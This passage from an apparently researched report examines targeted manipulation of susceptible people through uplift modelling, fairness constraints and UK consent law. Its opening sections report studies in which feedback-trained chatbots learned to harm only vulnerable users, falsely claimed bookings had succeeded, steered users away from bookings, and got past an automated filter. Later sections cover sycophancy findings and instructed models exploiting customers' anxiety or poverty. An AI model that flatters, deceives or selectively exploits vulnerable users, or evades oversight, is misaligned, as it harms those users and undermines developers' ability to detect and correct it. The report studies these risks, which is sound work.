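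More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because none came from someone looking for permission to gamble. A random sample of the model's own conversations would be better but could still be misleading. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, the overall rate of harm would be only 2%, and a reviewer who read 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users.

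The researchers tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved some benchmark scores. A developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the problem was getting better.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking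 setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini failed to catch this even though it was given the tool's error messages and told to treat hiding them as deception.

An automated judge can also introduce its own bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that training a model against a judge can make the model more inclined to agree with people when the judge's criteria express supportiveness as validating people and correcting them less.

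### How far the simulations can be trusted

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce selective harm, but they can't show how often it happens in real products. Language models generated the users, their ratings and their weaknesses, and parts of the set-up were deliberately unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice setting had good experiences after doing something harmful. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

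Simulated users also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were much quicker than real people to agree with a model. In conversations with real people, agreement by either side encouraged more agreement by the other, whereas in simulated conversations the model became less agreeable when the user became more agreeable. A simulation that leaves out this mutual escalation could understate the risk, while one whose users are too easily pleased could overstate it.

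Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small even in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest they mention, with 27 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. A more capable model should be better at working out which users are gameable, but it may also have stronger safety training, so we can't tell from size alone whether it would behave better or worse.

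Williams and colleagues cite some related evidence from real people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those models usually had no information about the person evaluating them, so they could learn only tricks that worked on evaluators in general. A chatbot that learns from its own users can use their messages, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, to help tell them apart.

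### When the model cannot tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to these experiments, found a different kind of harm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, to be an empathetic conversation partner. A larger model simulated the users and scored their emotional reactions, and these scores served as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50% without telling the model who they were.

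The researchers then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised it by three to four points.

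Endorsement rose by 11 points even among at-fault authors who explicitly asked the model to be honest with them, compared with 13 points among those who made no request. The models remained at least as good at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who were not, and they still endorsed the blameless more often, but they had become more willing to endorse both groups.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it instead mostly targeted users who said they wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault users who had not said they wanted it.

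This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which flattery depends on how well the model can identify the people who reward it. In these experiments, the hidden goal could be guessed from a user's first message only slightly better than chance. The model also seldom challenged anyone, so users who would have appreciated a challenge had few chances to reward it. The favourite-colour result is harder to reconcile with one run in which Zhang and colleagues gave each type of user an arbitrary tag and saw no targeting. That run also differed from the others in the kind of reward it settled on, so it doesn't show whether meaningless cues are enough for targeting.

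Both outcomes harm susceptible users, but selective harm affects fewer people and is harder to find than a general lowering of standards. A general lowering should show up in a test that includes people who are in the wrong, although standard tests of sycophancy and empathy missed it. The research again relied on simulated users, and language models labelled most of the replies, although their labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Five of six usable empathetic models released by other developers also endorsed at-fault authors more than the models they were built from did. Those empathetic models differed from their originals in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the reason.

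### Selective pressure without feedback training

Current models can also exploit vulnerable people selectively without having learned to do so from ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without instruction, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In their example, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund every time without the instruction, but once instructed, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

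To measure selectivity, the researchers paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They counted how often the model used the statement as a reason or as pressure, and compared the increases caused by the instruction:

selective exploitation = (increase for vulnerable customers) − (increase for the comparison customers)

For the nine open models, this was 6.7 percentage points for customers who said they were anxious and 10.4 points for those short of money. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these groups. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited less often than those who claimed to know a lot, by 3.4 points, so not every weakness made exploitation more likely.

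Some newer models did much better, though newer models are not always safer in this respect. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of its replies, and GPT-5.4-mini used financial strain as pressure less often than it used the opposite statement. But the newest Gemini model in the test had some of the largest selective effects, at 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for lack of money.

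Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers would have followed the advice. The models' behaviour came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback training would produce it. But many models already have the necessary skills, and training that rewarded sales could make them use those skills more often.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of feedback training going wrong in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

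The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

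OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off, but people appeared to like it in a trial with a small share of users, and OpenAI decided to release it.

This is good evidence that approval can be a harmful goal outside a simulation, but OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behaviour and doesn't report that vulnerable users got worse replies than others. The update looks more like the lowered bar that Zhang and colleagues found than the selective harm that Williams and colleagues found. OpenAI did find that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Memory could easily give the model cues for treating users differently, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the model used it that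 way.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of building a production chatbot, describes a similar problem with ratings. It reports that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict those ratings favoured flattery. The team tried training on the predictions directly, without success, and then used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This is again evidence of a weakness in the feedback signal, not of a model treating some users differently from others.

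### People who depend on chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people might be at risk. About 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change considerably.

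The figure counts people who seem attached. It doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the attachment, that these people would reward harmful replies, or that the model treated them differently. OpenAI also says an update reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, which suggests that a developer that looks for such users can train a model to treat them better.

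Even so, 0.15% of users is enough to affect training. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people, too few to influence the average rating or reveal a problem. But across the whole service, more than a million such people could give a model plenty of feedback to learn from.

In a month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT with different features, such as voice or text. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so unhappy people may have used the chatbot more, the chatbot may have made heavy users unhappier, or both.

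Interviews help explain why someone might keep rewarding a system that worries them. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Many had begun with ordinary tasks and drifted into personal conversations, often because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends. They valued the support but also described dependency and one-sided validation, and some carried on despite recognizing the risks. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether the chatbots treated them differently from other users. The paper cites more direct evidence from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed vulnerability. This effect was selective, but it came from training for warmth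 rather than from training on users' ratings.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether chatbots treat users unequally in real use. It audited about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The study classified what users disclosed and how the chatbot replied, then compared people with different levels of depression, anxiety, loneliness and attachment to the chatbot.

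When users described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they were at high psychological risk. By contrast, when high-risk users described inner distress, Replika was 26 points more likely to ask questions and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs. GPT-4.1 gave strongly attached users more warmth and less advice when they sought help, while Replika gave strongly attached users more advice when they described distress caused by outside events.

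Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small. Only five differences remained significant after their strictest statistical correction, and all five concerned what people talked about, not their psychological risk or attachment. The audit therefore provides tentative evidence that chatbots respond differently to vulnerable people, but no consistent evidence that chatbots exploit them. It also cannot show whether any difference came from feedback training, because the researchers observed only the finished products.

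A developer could test that directly by giving a model the same conversations before and after feedback training and comparing how its replies changed for vulnerable users and for others, much as Jiang and colleagues did with hidden instructions. Suppose harmful validation rose from 5% to 15% of replies to emotionally dependent users, and from 5% to 7% of replies to everyone else. The difference between those increases, eight percentage points, would be the selective harm that training added. If the rate rose to 15% for both groups, training would have made the model worse for everyone but added no selective harm. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and of emotionally attached users do not include this comparison.

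## Whether fairness constraints prevent it

A company worried about whom its targeting rule selects can require the rule to be fair between groups, such as men and women or younger and older customers. Researchers developed most of these fairness constraints for loans, jobs, training and other things that people want. They can work very differently when the intervention is a message that manipulates some of its recipients.

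### What the constraints require

The simplest constraint is equal treatment rates, often called demographic parity. As before, D is 1 for people the rule selects and 0 for everyone else. Let G be a person's group. The rule must select the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

A looser version, the "80% rule" from American hiring guidelines, allows one group's selection rate to be as low as 80% of the other's. A company can equalize the rates by ranking each group separately and contacting, say, the top 10% of each. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, note that the law may forbid separate rankings because they treat people differently according to their group. Removing group membership from the data doesn't guarantee equal rates, because other characteristics can stand in for it.

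Equal treatment rates take no account of whom the intervention helps. A job-training scheme could select 10% of men and 10% of women, but choose mostly men who need the training to get a job and women who would find one anyway. Equal treatment among true persuadables rules this out:

P(D = 1 | G = a, Y(1) > Y(0)) = P(D = 1 | G = b, Y(1) > Y(0))

If the scheme reaches 40% of the men who would get a job only with its help, it must also reach 40% of such women.

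Equal accuracy concerns the scores and not the selection. The average error in the estimated effects for group g is

b(g) = E[τ̂(X) − τ(X) | G = g]

and it should be zero in every group. Otherwise the rule will tend to select too many people from groups whose effects the model overestimates.

A decision rule is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have made the same decision had they belonged to a different group (had a woman been a man, for example), allowing for everything else about them that would have changed as a result. Related causal definitions distinguish between the ways a person's group can affect a decision, some of which may be acceptable. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of job training, which may help one group less because employers discriminate against its members, or because its members look for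 work in occupations where advice on job hunting makes little difference. Only the first explanation clearly points to an injustice, but few programmes collect the information needed to tell the two apart.

Viviano and Bradic object that fairness constraints can leave everyone worse off. Their alternative, fair policy targeting, starts with the average benefit to each group:

W(g) = E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) · D | G = g]

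It discards any rule that the planner could replace with one that benefits one group more and the other no less. Of the rules that remain, it picks the least unfair, by whatever measure of unfairness the planner prefers. Viviano and Bradic applied it to 335 applicants for an entrepreneurship programme for North American students, 26% of them women, and allowed at most 150 places. They estimated how many applicants would be working in their start-up after the programme under different rules:

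| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Largest total benefit, but ignoring gender and benefiting women at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Fair policy targeting, with selection rates as equal as possible | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The constraint in the middle row lowered the estimates for both women and men. With so few applicants, the small difference for men could easily be noise, but the example shows how a rule meant to protect women could leave them worse off.

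### Why nobody can count the persuadables a rule misses

A company can use its own records to check whether it treats groups at equal rates, but it can't check this in the same way for true persuadables, because nobody knows who they are.

Suppose a company's rule selects 100 people from a group of 1,000 customers to receive a message. The message would raise the purchase rate from 20% to 50% among those 100, and from 20% to 25% among the other 900. If it puts nobody off, 30 of the selected customers and 45 of the others are persuadables, so the rule reaches 30 out of 75, or 40%. But if 10% of the other 900 are sleeping dogs, then 15% of the 900 must be persuadables for the net effect to be five points. That makes 135 people, so the rule reaches only 30 persuadables out of 165, or 18%. An experiment would show the same purchase rates in both cases.

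Kallus and Zhou prove that this problem is general, and that a larger experiment doesn't solve it. They offer two responses. One is to assume that the intervention never has the opposite of its intended effect, in which case the share of persuadables reached in group a is

E[τ(X) | D = 1, G = a] · P(D = 1 | G = a) / E[τ(X) | G = a]

This assumption is more plausible for job training than for marketing, where retention calls have driven some customers away. The other response is to assume only a limit on how common sleeping dogs are and calculate the range of possible answers. If no type of customer includes more than 10% sleeping dogs, the rule above reaches between 18% and 47% of the persuadables. Two groups with identical experimental results could therefore differ by up to 29 percentage points.

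Kallus and Zhou applied these bounds to an experiment with about 7,950 French job-seekers, in which a public training programme had a small average benefit of 2.3 percentage points. The bounds were wide because the programme made a difference to few people. They found little or no sign of a gap by nationality or gender among people the training would help. Within that group, however, a rule based on estimated effects would probably offer training to a smaller share of over-26s than of younger people, with a difference of up to ten percentage points.

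Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, replace the missing ground truth with estimates they call surrogate labels. After a campaign, they compare what each recipient did with what a model predicts they would have done without the offer. For everyone else, they compare what the model predicts they would have done with the offer with what they actually did. They label the people with the largest differences as those who should have got the offer, and an auditor can then treat these people as the true persuadables.

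Kadıoğlu and Michalský tested the method on ten Starbucks campaigns and 17,000 customers. Each customer had days with and without a promotion in the same month, and they treated these as showing both potential outcomes. When they selected a tenth of customers, the surrogate labels closed between 16% and 85% of the profit gap between the uplift model's choices and the best possible ones, with an average of 44%. The uplift models were weak, and nine of the ten made less money than sending no offers.

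Surrogate labels inherit the errors of the models that produce them. If a model underestimates how often older customers buy when they get an offer, the company will miss some older persuadables. The same mistake will then lower their surrogate scores, so the audit may not count them as missed.

The Starbucks audit also shows that the result of a fairness test depends heavily on the chosen tolerance. In one campaign, the model selected high-income customers 2.7 times as often as low-income customers. All the measures that use surrogate labels were within the acceptable range, but Kadıoğlu and Michalský allowed differences of up to 20 percentage points. The reported figures imply that the model selected about 16% of high-income customers and 6% of low-income customers, a difference of ten points. When a company contacts only a tenth of its customers, a tolerance of 20 points permits very unequal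 treatment.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer research focuses on quantities a company can measure. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies the average error b(g), which is the model's average prediction for group g minus the group's true average effect, as measured by an experiment. The paper presents this error as a matter of statistical accuracy, not fairness, but an equal-accuracy constraint would require a company to measure it.

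Their main data come from a Booking.com experiment in early 2020 that offered a free benefit, with 18.5 million website sessions in each arm. The effects predicted by the company's existing model varied much less between users' countries than the measured effects did. In standard deviations of the measured effects, the model's errors ranged from about −2 to more than +4 for the smallest countries, but stayed between −1 and +1 for the five largest.

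The obvious remedy is to subtract each group's estimated error from its members' scores, but in small groups that estimate is itself noisy. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of it. If the true error is b and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the best fraction is

γ = b² / (b² + σ²)

For an error b of two points, γ is 80% if the standard error is one point and 50% if it is two. A company doesn't know b, so it has to estimate γ from the data. The corrections reduced the largest overestimate at Booking.com from more than four units to just over one. On Criteo's advertising data, subtracting the whole estimated error reduced simulated profits the most, while some of the more cautious corrections caused no statistically significant loss.

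Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, aim for equal treatment rates across groups when there are several possible treatments. They train one neural network to choose a good treatment for each person and another to predict the person's group from the first network's internal calculations. The first network is also trained to make the group hard to predict. A further penalty discourages any remaining correlation between the first network's output and the group.

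The disparity scale runs from 0, when both groups get each treatment equally often, to 1, when the groups never get the same treatment. One of the three datasets comes from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and three possible strategies. The two groups were customers who had and had not bought women's merchandise in the previous year. The method that produced the most website visits had a disparity of 0.50 and a visit rate of 18.4%. FairITR reduced the disparity to 0.05 with a visit rate of 18.3%. Removing the purchase history from the other method's data only reduced its disparity to 0.48. In a trial of stroke treatments with 19,435 patients, where the groups came from richer and poorer countries, FairITR had both the lowest disparity and the best estimated outcomes of the methods tested.

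De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, argue that a company need not equalize the scores of people it will never contact. Their method penalizes differences only between the top-scoring customers in each group, by minimizing

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · difference between the groups' top scores

where λ sets how much fairness matters. They compared it with equalizing all the scores on two datasets about customers who leave, with 7,032 and 44,942 people, and a standard dataset of 32,561 adults. The protected characteristic was sex. Concentrating on the top scores generally allowed more accurate predictions for the same degree of fairness. In the smaller customer dataset, De Vos and colleagues altered some outcomes to create different amounts of bias. The two approaches did about equally well when the bias was mild, but the new one pulled ahead when it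 was severe, especially if the company contacted few people. These are response models, although a company could apply the same penalty to uplift scores.

These results weaken the common objection that fairness constraints make targeting much less effective. In the email experiment, a company could have equalized treatment almost completely while losing about one visit per thousand customers. Whether equal treatment would protect anyone from manipulation is a separate question.

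### A fair rule that selects only susceptible people

Return to the company with 1,000 customers, and add a second group of 1,000 who respond in exactly the same way. In each group, suppose the 100 people with the large effect are highly susceptible to manipulation, and that the message works on them by exploiting this. The company contacts the 10% of each group with the highest scores. Its rule passes every test above:

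| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates | The rule selects 10% of each group |
| Equal treatment among true persuadables | It reaches 40% of them in each group, if the message puts nobody off |
| Equal accuracy | The average error is zero in each group, if the scores are correct |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing a person's group would not change the decision, if group has no influence on susceptibility or anything else in the scores |
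| Fair policy targeting | No other use of 200 messages would cause more purchases in one group without causing fewer in the other, and both groups gain equally |

All 200 people who get the message are susceptible. If the company had chosen 200 customers at random, about 20 would have been.

The constraints miss this because they compare groups and say little about whom the rule selects within each one. Let N(g) be the size of a group, r(g) the share of it that the rule selects, and s(g) the share of those selected who are susceptible. The number of susceptible targets is

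Σ N(g) · r(g) · s(g), summed over the groups

Equal treatment rates make r(g) the same for every group but don't limit s(g), which is 100% here. Correcting the average error in each group's scores doesn't help either. As Persson and colleagues point out, the correction shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so a rule that contacts the top 10% of each group selects the same people before and after.

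Susceptibility could itself define the groups. If the company knew who was susceptible and had to contact susceptible people and everyone else at the same rate, only 20 of its 200 targets would be susceptible. But fairness research usually starts with characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race, gender, age and marital status. The studies above also use income, nationality, type of health insurance and past purchases, but none uses a measure of how easily people are manipulated.

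Another reason is that most of the constraints treat the intervention as a benefit to share out. Viviano and Bradic explain that a planner shouldn't minimize unfairness alone, because a rule that helps nobody is perfectly equal. Fair policy targeting rejects that rule because both groups could do better. This makes sense for their entrepreneurship programme, but if the recorded benefit is a purchase that harms the buyer, the method rejects the one rule that would protect everybody. The method would work differently if W(g) measured customers' welfare, but the protection would then come from measuring welfare correctly rather than from comparing groups.

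Requiring equal treatment among true persuadables has a similar problem. The persuadables in a training programme are people who would get a job only with help, but in a manipulative campaign many of them are people who would buy only if someone exploited a weakness in their judgement. The constraint would then give susceptible people in every group the same chance of being exploited.

Greater accuracy can even increase the harm. Persson and colleagues give the example of a small customer segment that responds strongly to promotions, perhaps because its members have low incomes. A model trained on all customers would tend to underestimate the effect on this segment, so correcting the error would send it more offers. If the offer were an honest discount, both the customers and the company would benefit. But a lender might advertise expensive loans to everyone with an estimated effect above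 15 points. If its model estimated an effect of 12 points for a small group of heavily indebted people whose true effect was 20, they would not be shown the ads until the error was corrected.

### When group constraints help

Fairness constraints can still help despite these objections. Susceptibility may partly correlate with age, disability or poverty, in which case a constraint on those groups will limit some of the targeting of susceptible people, even if nobody has measured susceptibility. Poorer people can also lose more from the same mistake. If a rule selects them more often, equalizing selection rates between income groups may reduce total harm even when rich and poor people are equally easy to manipulate.

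Unequal targeting can also be wrong in itself. If Donald Trump's 2016 campaign did single out Black Americans for "Deterrence", comparing targeting rates by race would have revealed the pattern without any estimate of how many people stayed at home. Requiring equal targeting rates would be a poor remedy, however, because the campaign could comply by trying to discourage the same share of white voters.

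How much a group constraint helps depends on where the susceptible people are. Suppose a company has 1,000 older and 1,000 younger customers and sends 200 messages to the people with the largest effects. It then has to send 100 to each group:

| Who has the largest effects | Susceptible targets without the constraint | Susceptible targets with it |
|---|---|---|
| 180 susceptible older people and 20 susceptible younger people | 200 | 120 |
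| 100 susceptible people in each group | 200 | 200 |
| 200 older people who learn something useful, followed by 100 susceptible younger people | 0 | 100 |

In the first case, the constraint helps because the company runs out of susceptible younger people and has to send 80 messages to others. In the second, each group has enough susceptible people to use up its messages, so nothing changes. In the third, the constraint moves 100 messages from people who would have benefited to people whom the message will manipulate. The company might not be able to tell from its purchase records and group totals which case it was in.

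An audit can detect the first case using only the customers' ages and the list of people the company contacted. The company selects 18% of its older customers and 2% of its younger ones, which violates the 80% rule. But if 110 of the susceptible people were older and 90 were younger, the rates would be 11% and 9%. The lower rate would be 82% of the higher one, so the company would pass even though everyone it targeted was susceptible.

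The evidence on how closely susceptibility follows such groups is mixed. The experiments with dark patterns gave conflicting results on education, and there is even less evidence on disability. In the study of forgotten subscriptions, borrowing cash on a card predicted profitable inertia better than neighbourhood demographics did. Grouping people by financial behaviour may therefore reveal more about susceptibility than grouping them by age or address, but fairness audits do not usually compare groups defined by financial behaviour.

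Audits also have to cover each campaign separately. In the Starbucks campaign described above, the model favoured older customers, women and people with high incomes. In another, it favoured men and people with below-average incomes. An average over all the campaigns could make both patterns look smaller than they were.

Even when an audit finds the right problem, a company can satisfy the constraint without solving it. In the first case in the table, suppose the message raises purchase rates by 30 percentage points among susceptible people and by five among everyone else. The company could lower the selection rate for older customers from 18% to 2%. Only 40 susceptible people would then get the message, and the company would lose 48 sales. It could instead raise the rate for younger customers from 2% to 18%. That would add 160 people who are not susceptible and about eight sales, and all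 200 susceptible people would still get the message. Both changes equalize the treatment rates, but a company that wants more sales will prefer the second, which protects nobody, as long as the profit from eight sales covers the cost of sending 160 messages.

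## Whether consent prevents it

A consent requirement lets each person refuse to be targeted, while a fairness constraint leaves that choice to the company. If compulsive gamblers kept themselves off the invented casino's list, nobody would have to measure their susceptibility. How well this protects people depends on what counts as consent, what they consent to, and who refuses.

### What counts as valid consent

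The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets a company use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, and another is the company's "legitimate interests", which requires nobody's agreement. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of consent when it left the EU, and separate British regulations require consent for most marketing emails and for cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

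Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026), the leading English judgment on the subject, reviews several earlier cases in which companies failed:

| Requirement | Meaning | A case that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person has a real choice and can refuse without a penalty | The phone company Orange Romania made customers fill in an extra form to refuse |
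| Specific | The person agrees to this particular use of the data | Leave.EU advertised insurance to people who had signed up for a Brexit newsletter |
| Informed | The company explains clearly what it will do | The lottery site Planet49 did not explain its cookies in enough detail |
| Unambiguous | The person takes an active step | Planet49 ticked the box in advance |

In all these cases, the problem was how the company asked for consent. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, the company may have asked properly but received consent from someone who could hardly refuse.

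### The High Court's ruling

A problem gambler whom the courts called RTM used the websites of Sky Betting and Gaming. He activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences, and two days later it began sending him offers. In April 2018, after Sky Betting redesigned its consent process for the GDPR, he ticked boxes stating that he had read and accepted the new terms and privacy notice. He told the court that he remembered none of this and that, if he did tick the boxes, it was to make the material go away. SBC News (2026) puts his losses at £45,000.

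Computer Weekly's *High Court* describes evidence that Sky Betting held about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used propensity models to choose offers and fed customers' responses to each campaign back into the system. Propensity models are a kind of response model, so the company may not have estimated treatment effects at all. Its witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be the ones most at risk. The models classed RTM as high-value but never as risky enough for the company to stop marketing to him. The financial thresholds for stopping were so high that a man of modest means could not reach them even by spending everything he had.

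In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that RTM's consent was ineffective. She asked whether he had understood and wanted what he agreed to, or had at least freely chosen to agree without finding out. She also asked whether the company had adequate evidence of his consent. Most people tick boxes without reading the text, and the judge saw no problem with that if it was their own choice. But she found that RTM's ticking was bound up with his craving to gamble. She said the decision was possibly "a fine balance", but held that the cookies, the profiling and the marketing were all unlawful.

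### The Court of Appeal's objective test

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is something a person does, such as ticking a box, and not a state of mind. Each of the four requirements is also objective. A court should look at what the company told its customers, what the customer did in reply, and the general relationship between the two sides, not at whether the particular customer was vulnerable.

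Warby's main argument was the practical one that a company can design a process that gives people clear information and a real choice, but can't guarantee that nobody who uses it is secretly addicted. Under the High Court's test, even the best process would sometimes produce unlawful marketing. Companies that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would a company whose customer ticked the box because a blackmailer told him to, an example raised at the hearing. Warby also objected that the High Court had measured the "quality" of RTM's consent on a scale with no units and no clear threshold. English law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, including irrational ones. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026) summarises the result as a distinction between capacity, which still matters, and vulnerability, which does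 not.

This reasoning is strongest where the company could not have known about the addiction. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, therefore proposed a compromise, under which consent could fail if the company knew or should have known that the customer was vulnerable. The Court of Appeal rejected that too, because a court would have to decide whether an addiction had impaired the customer's judgement and then what the company knew about it, and the company could have to prove that it did not know. Warby also pointed out that the GDPR has a special rule for children, which requires companies to make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. This implies that they need not make similar checks on adults.

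Consent is therefore equally valid from a customer who mildly likes free bets and from one who can't resist them, even if the company can tell them apart from its own data.

### Fair processing as another route

The GDPR also requires companies to use personal data fairly, whether or not they have consent. Warby suggested that it might be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew or should have known that a disability or outside pressure had compromised the person's ability to choose. He added that if a customer tells the company about such a problem, ticking a box might no longer be an "unambiguous" sign of agreement. These remarks were not part of the decision, and RTM had not argued his case this way. The law firm Lewis Silkin nevertheless advises companies that hold signs of a customer's vulnerability to record how they responded, since doing nothing could count against them.

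Sky Betting's lawyer had already conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its legitimate interests to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The High Court had not found that Sky Betting had such grounds.

Much depends on what "should have known" means for a company that deals in probabilities. Two thirds of the invented casino's late-night depositors were compulsive gamblers. A court would have to decide whether a company with those records should have known that a particular depositor was one, and Warby did not say how high the probability must be. If courts demand near certainty, companies will have a reason not to run audits like the one described earlier, because the results would give them knowledge they could otherwise deny having. Evans (2026) reports in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* that a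 ruling on the suicide of a gambler named Luke Ashton has narrowed when an operator can be held, in negligence law, to have known of a customer's disorder. Companies will probably cite that ruling in fairness claims, although those are a different kind of case.

Lopez (2026), a partner at the firm that represented Sky Betting, reports in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that the Court of Appeal also found that RTM had validly consented to direct marketing. It sent his remaining claims, including unfair processing, to a different High Court judge and awarded Sky Betting the costs of the appeal. On 28 September 2026, the Supreme Court gave RTM partial permission to appeal. Its public summary of the appeal, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues: whether consent has subjective elements, when an appeal court may decide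 a point without hearing from one side, and when it may send a case to a new judge. The summary does not specify which of these the permission covers, so it is unclear whether the Supreme Court will review the objective test. Either way, courts in the EU do not have to follow the English ruling.

### Agreeing to data use and agreeing to influence

Data-protection consent concerns what a company does with information. Someone who ticks a box for "personalised offers" has agreed to let the company use her records to choose offers, but not to a countdown clock with no real deadline or a system that learns she gives in when she is tired. If the company showed everyone the clock, it would not need personal data to choose the recipients, but the manipulation would be just as bad.

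A company could ask for consent to the influence itself. People sometimes agree to this, for example by installing an app that nags them to exercise. But if a company wrote "we will message you when you find it hardest to refuse," most people would presumably decline, so a company that wants agreement has a reason to write "to improve your experience" instead. Even fuller disclosure might not be enough, because in the experiment described earlier, personality-matched ads still had an advantage when people were warned about the targeting.

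Companies can also rely on grounds other than consent. Sky Betting argued that its legitimate interests were a separate justification for profiling customers. British rules let a company email existing customers about similar products without prior consent, provided it gave them a simple way to refuse. The GDPR gives everyone an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, but they have to know about the profiling and take the trouble to object. The High Court believed RTM when he said he was astounded to learn how much Sky Betting had been doing.

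### Who refuses

A right to refuse protects only the people who use it. Suppose the invented casino has to ask its 10,000 users for permission to send bonuses, and 80% of the compulsive gamblers agree, compared with 40% of everyone else. The casino then has a list of 4,200 people, including 400 compulsive gamblers. If the bonus affects those who agree as much as it would have affected those who refuse, ranking the list by estimated effect sends 400 of the 500 bonuses to compulsive gamblers and causes 80 extra deposits. At $200 a deposit, the harm is $16,000, compared with $20,000 when the casino didn't ask. The harm fell by only a fifth, even though 58% of all users refused, because only a fifth of the compulsive gamblers refused.

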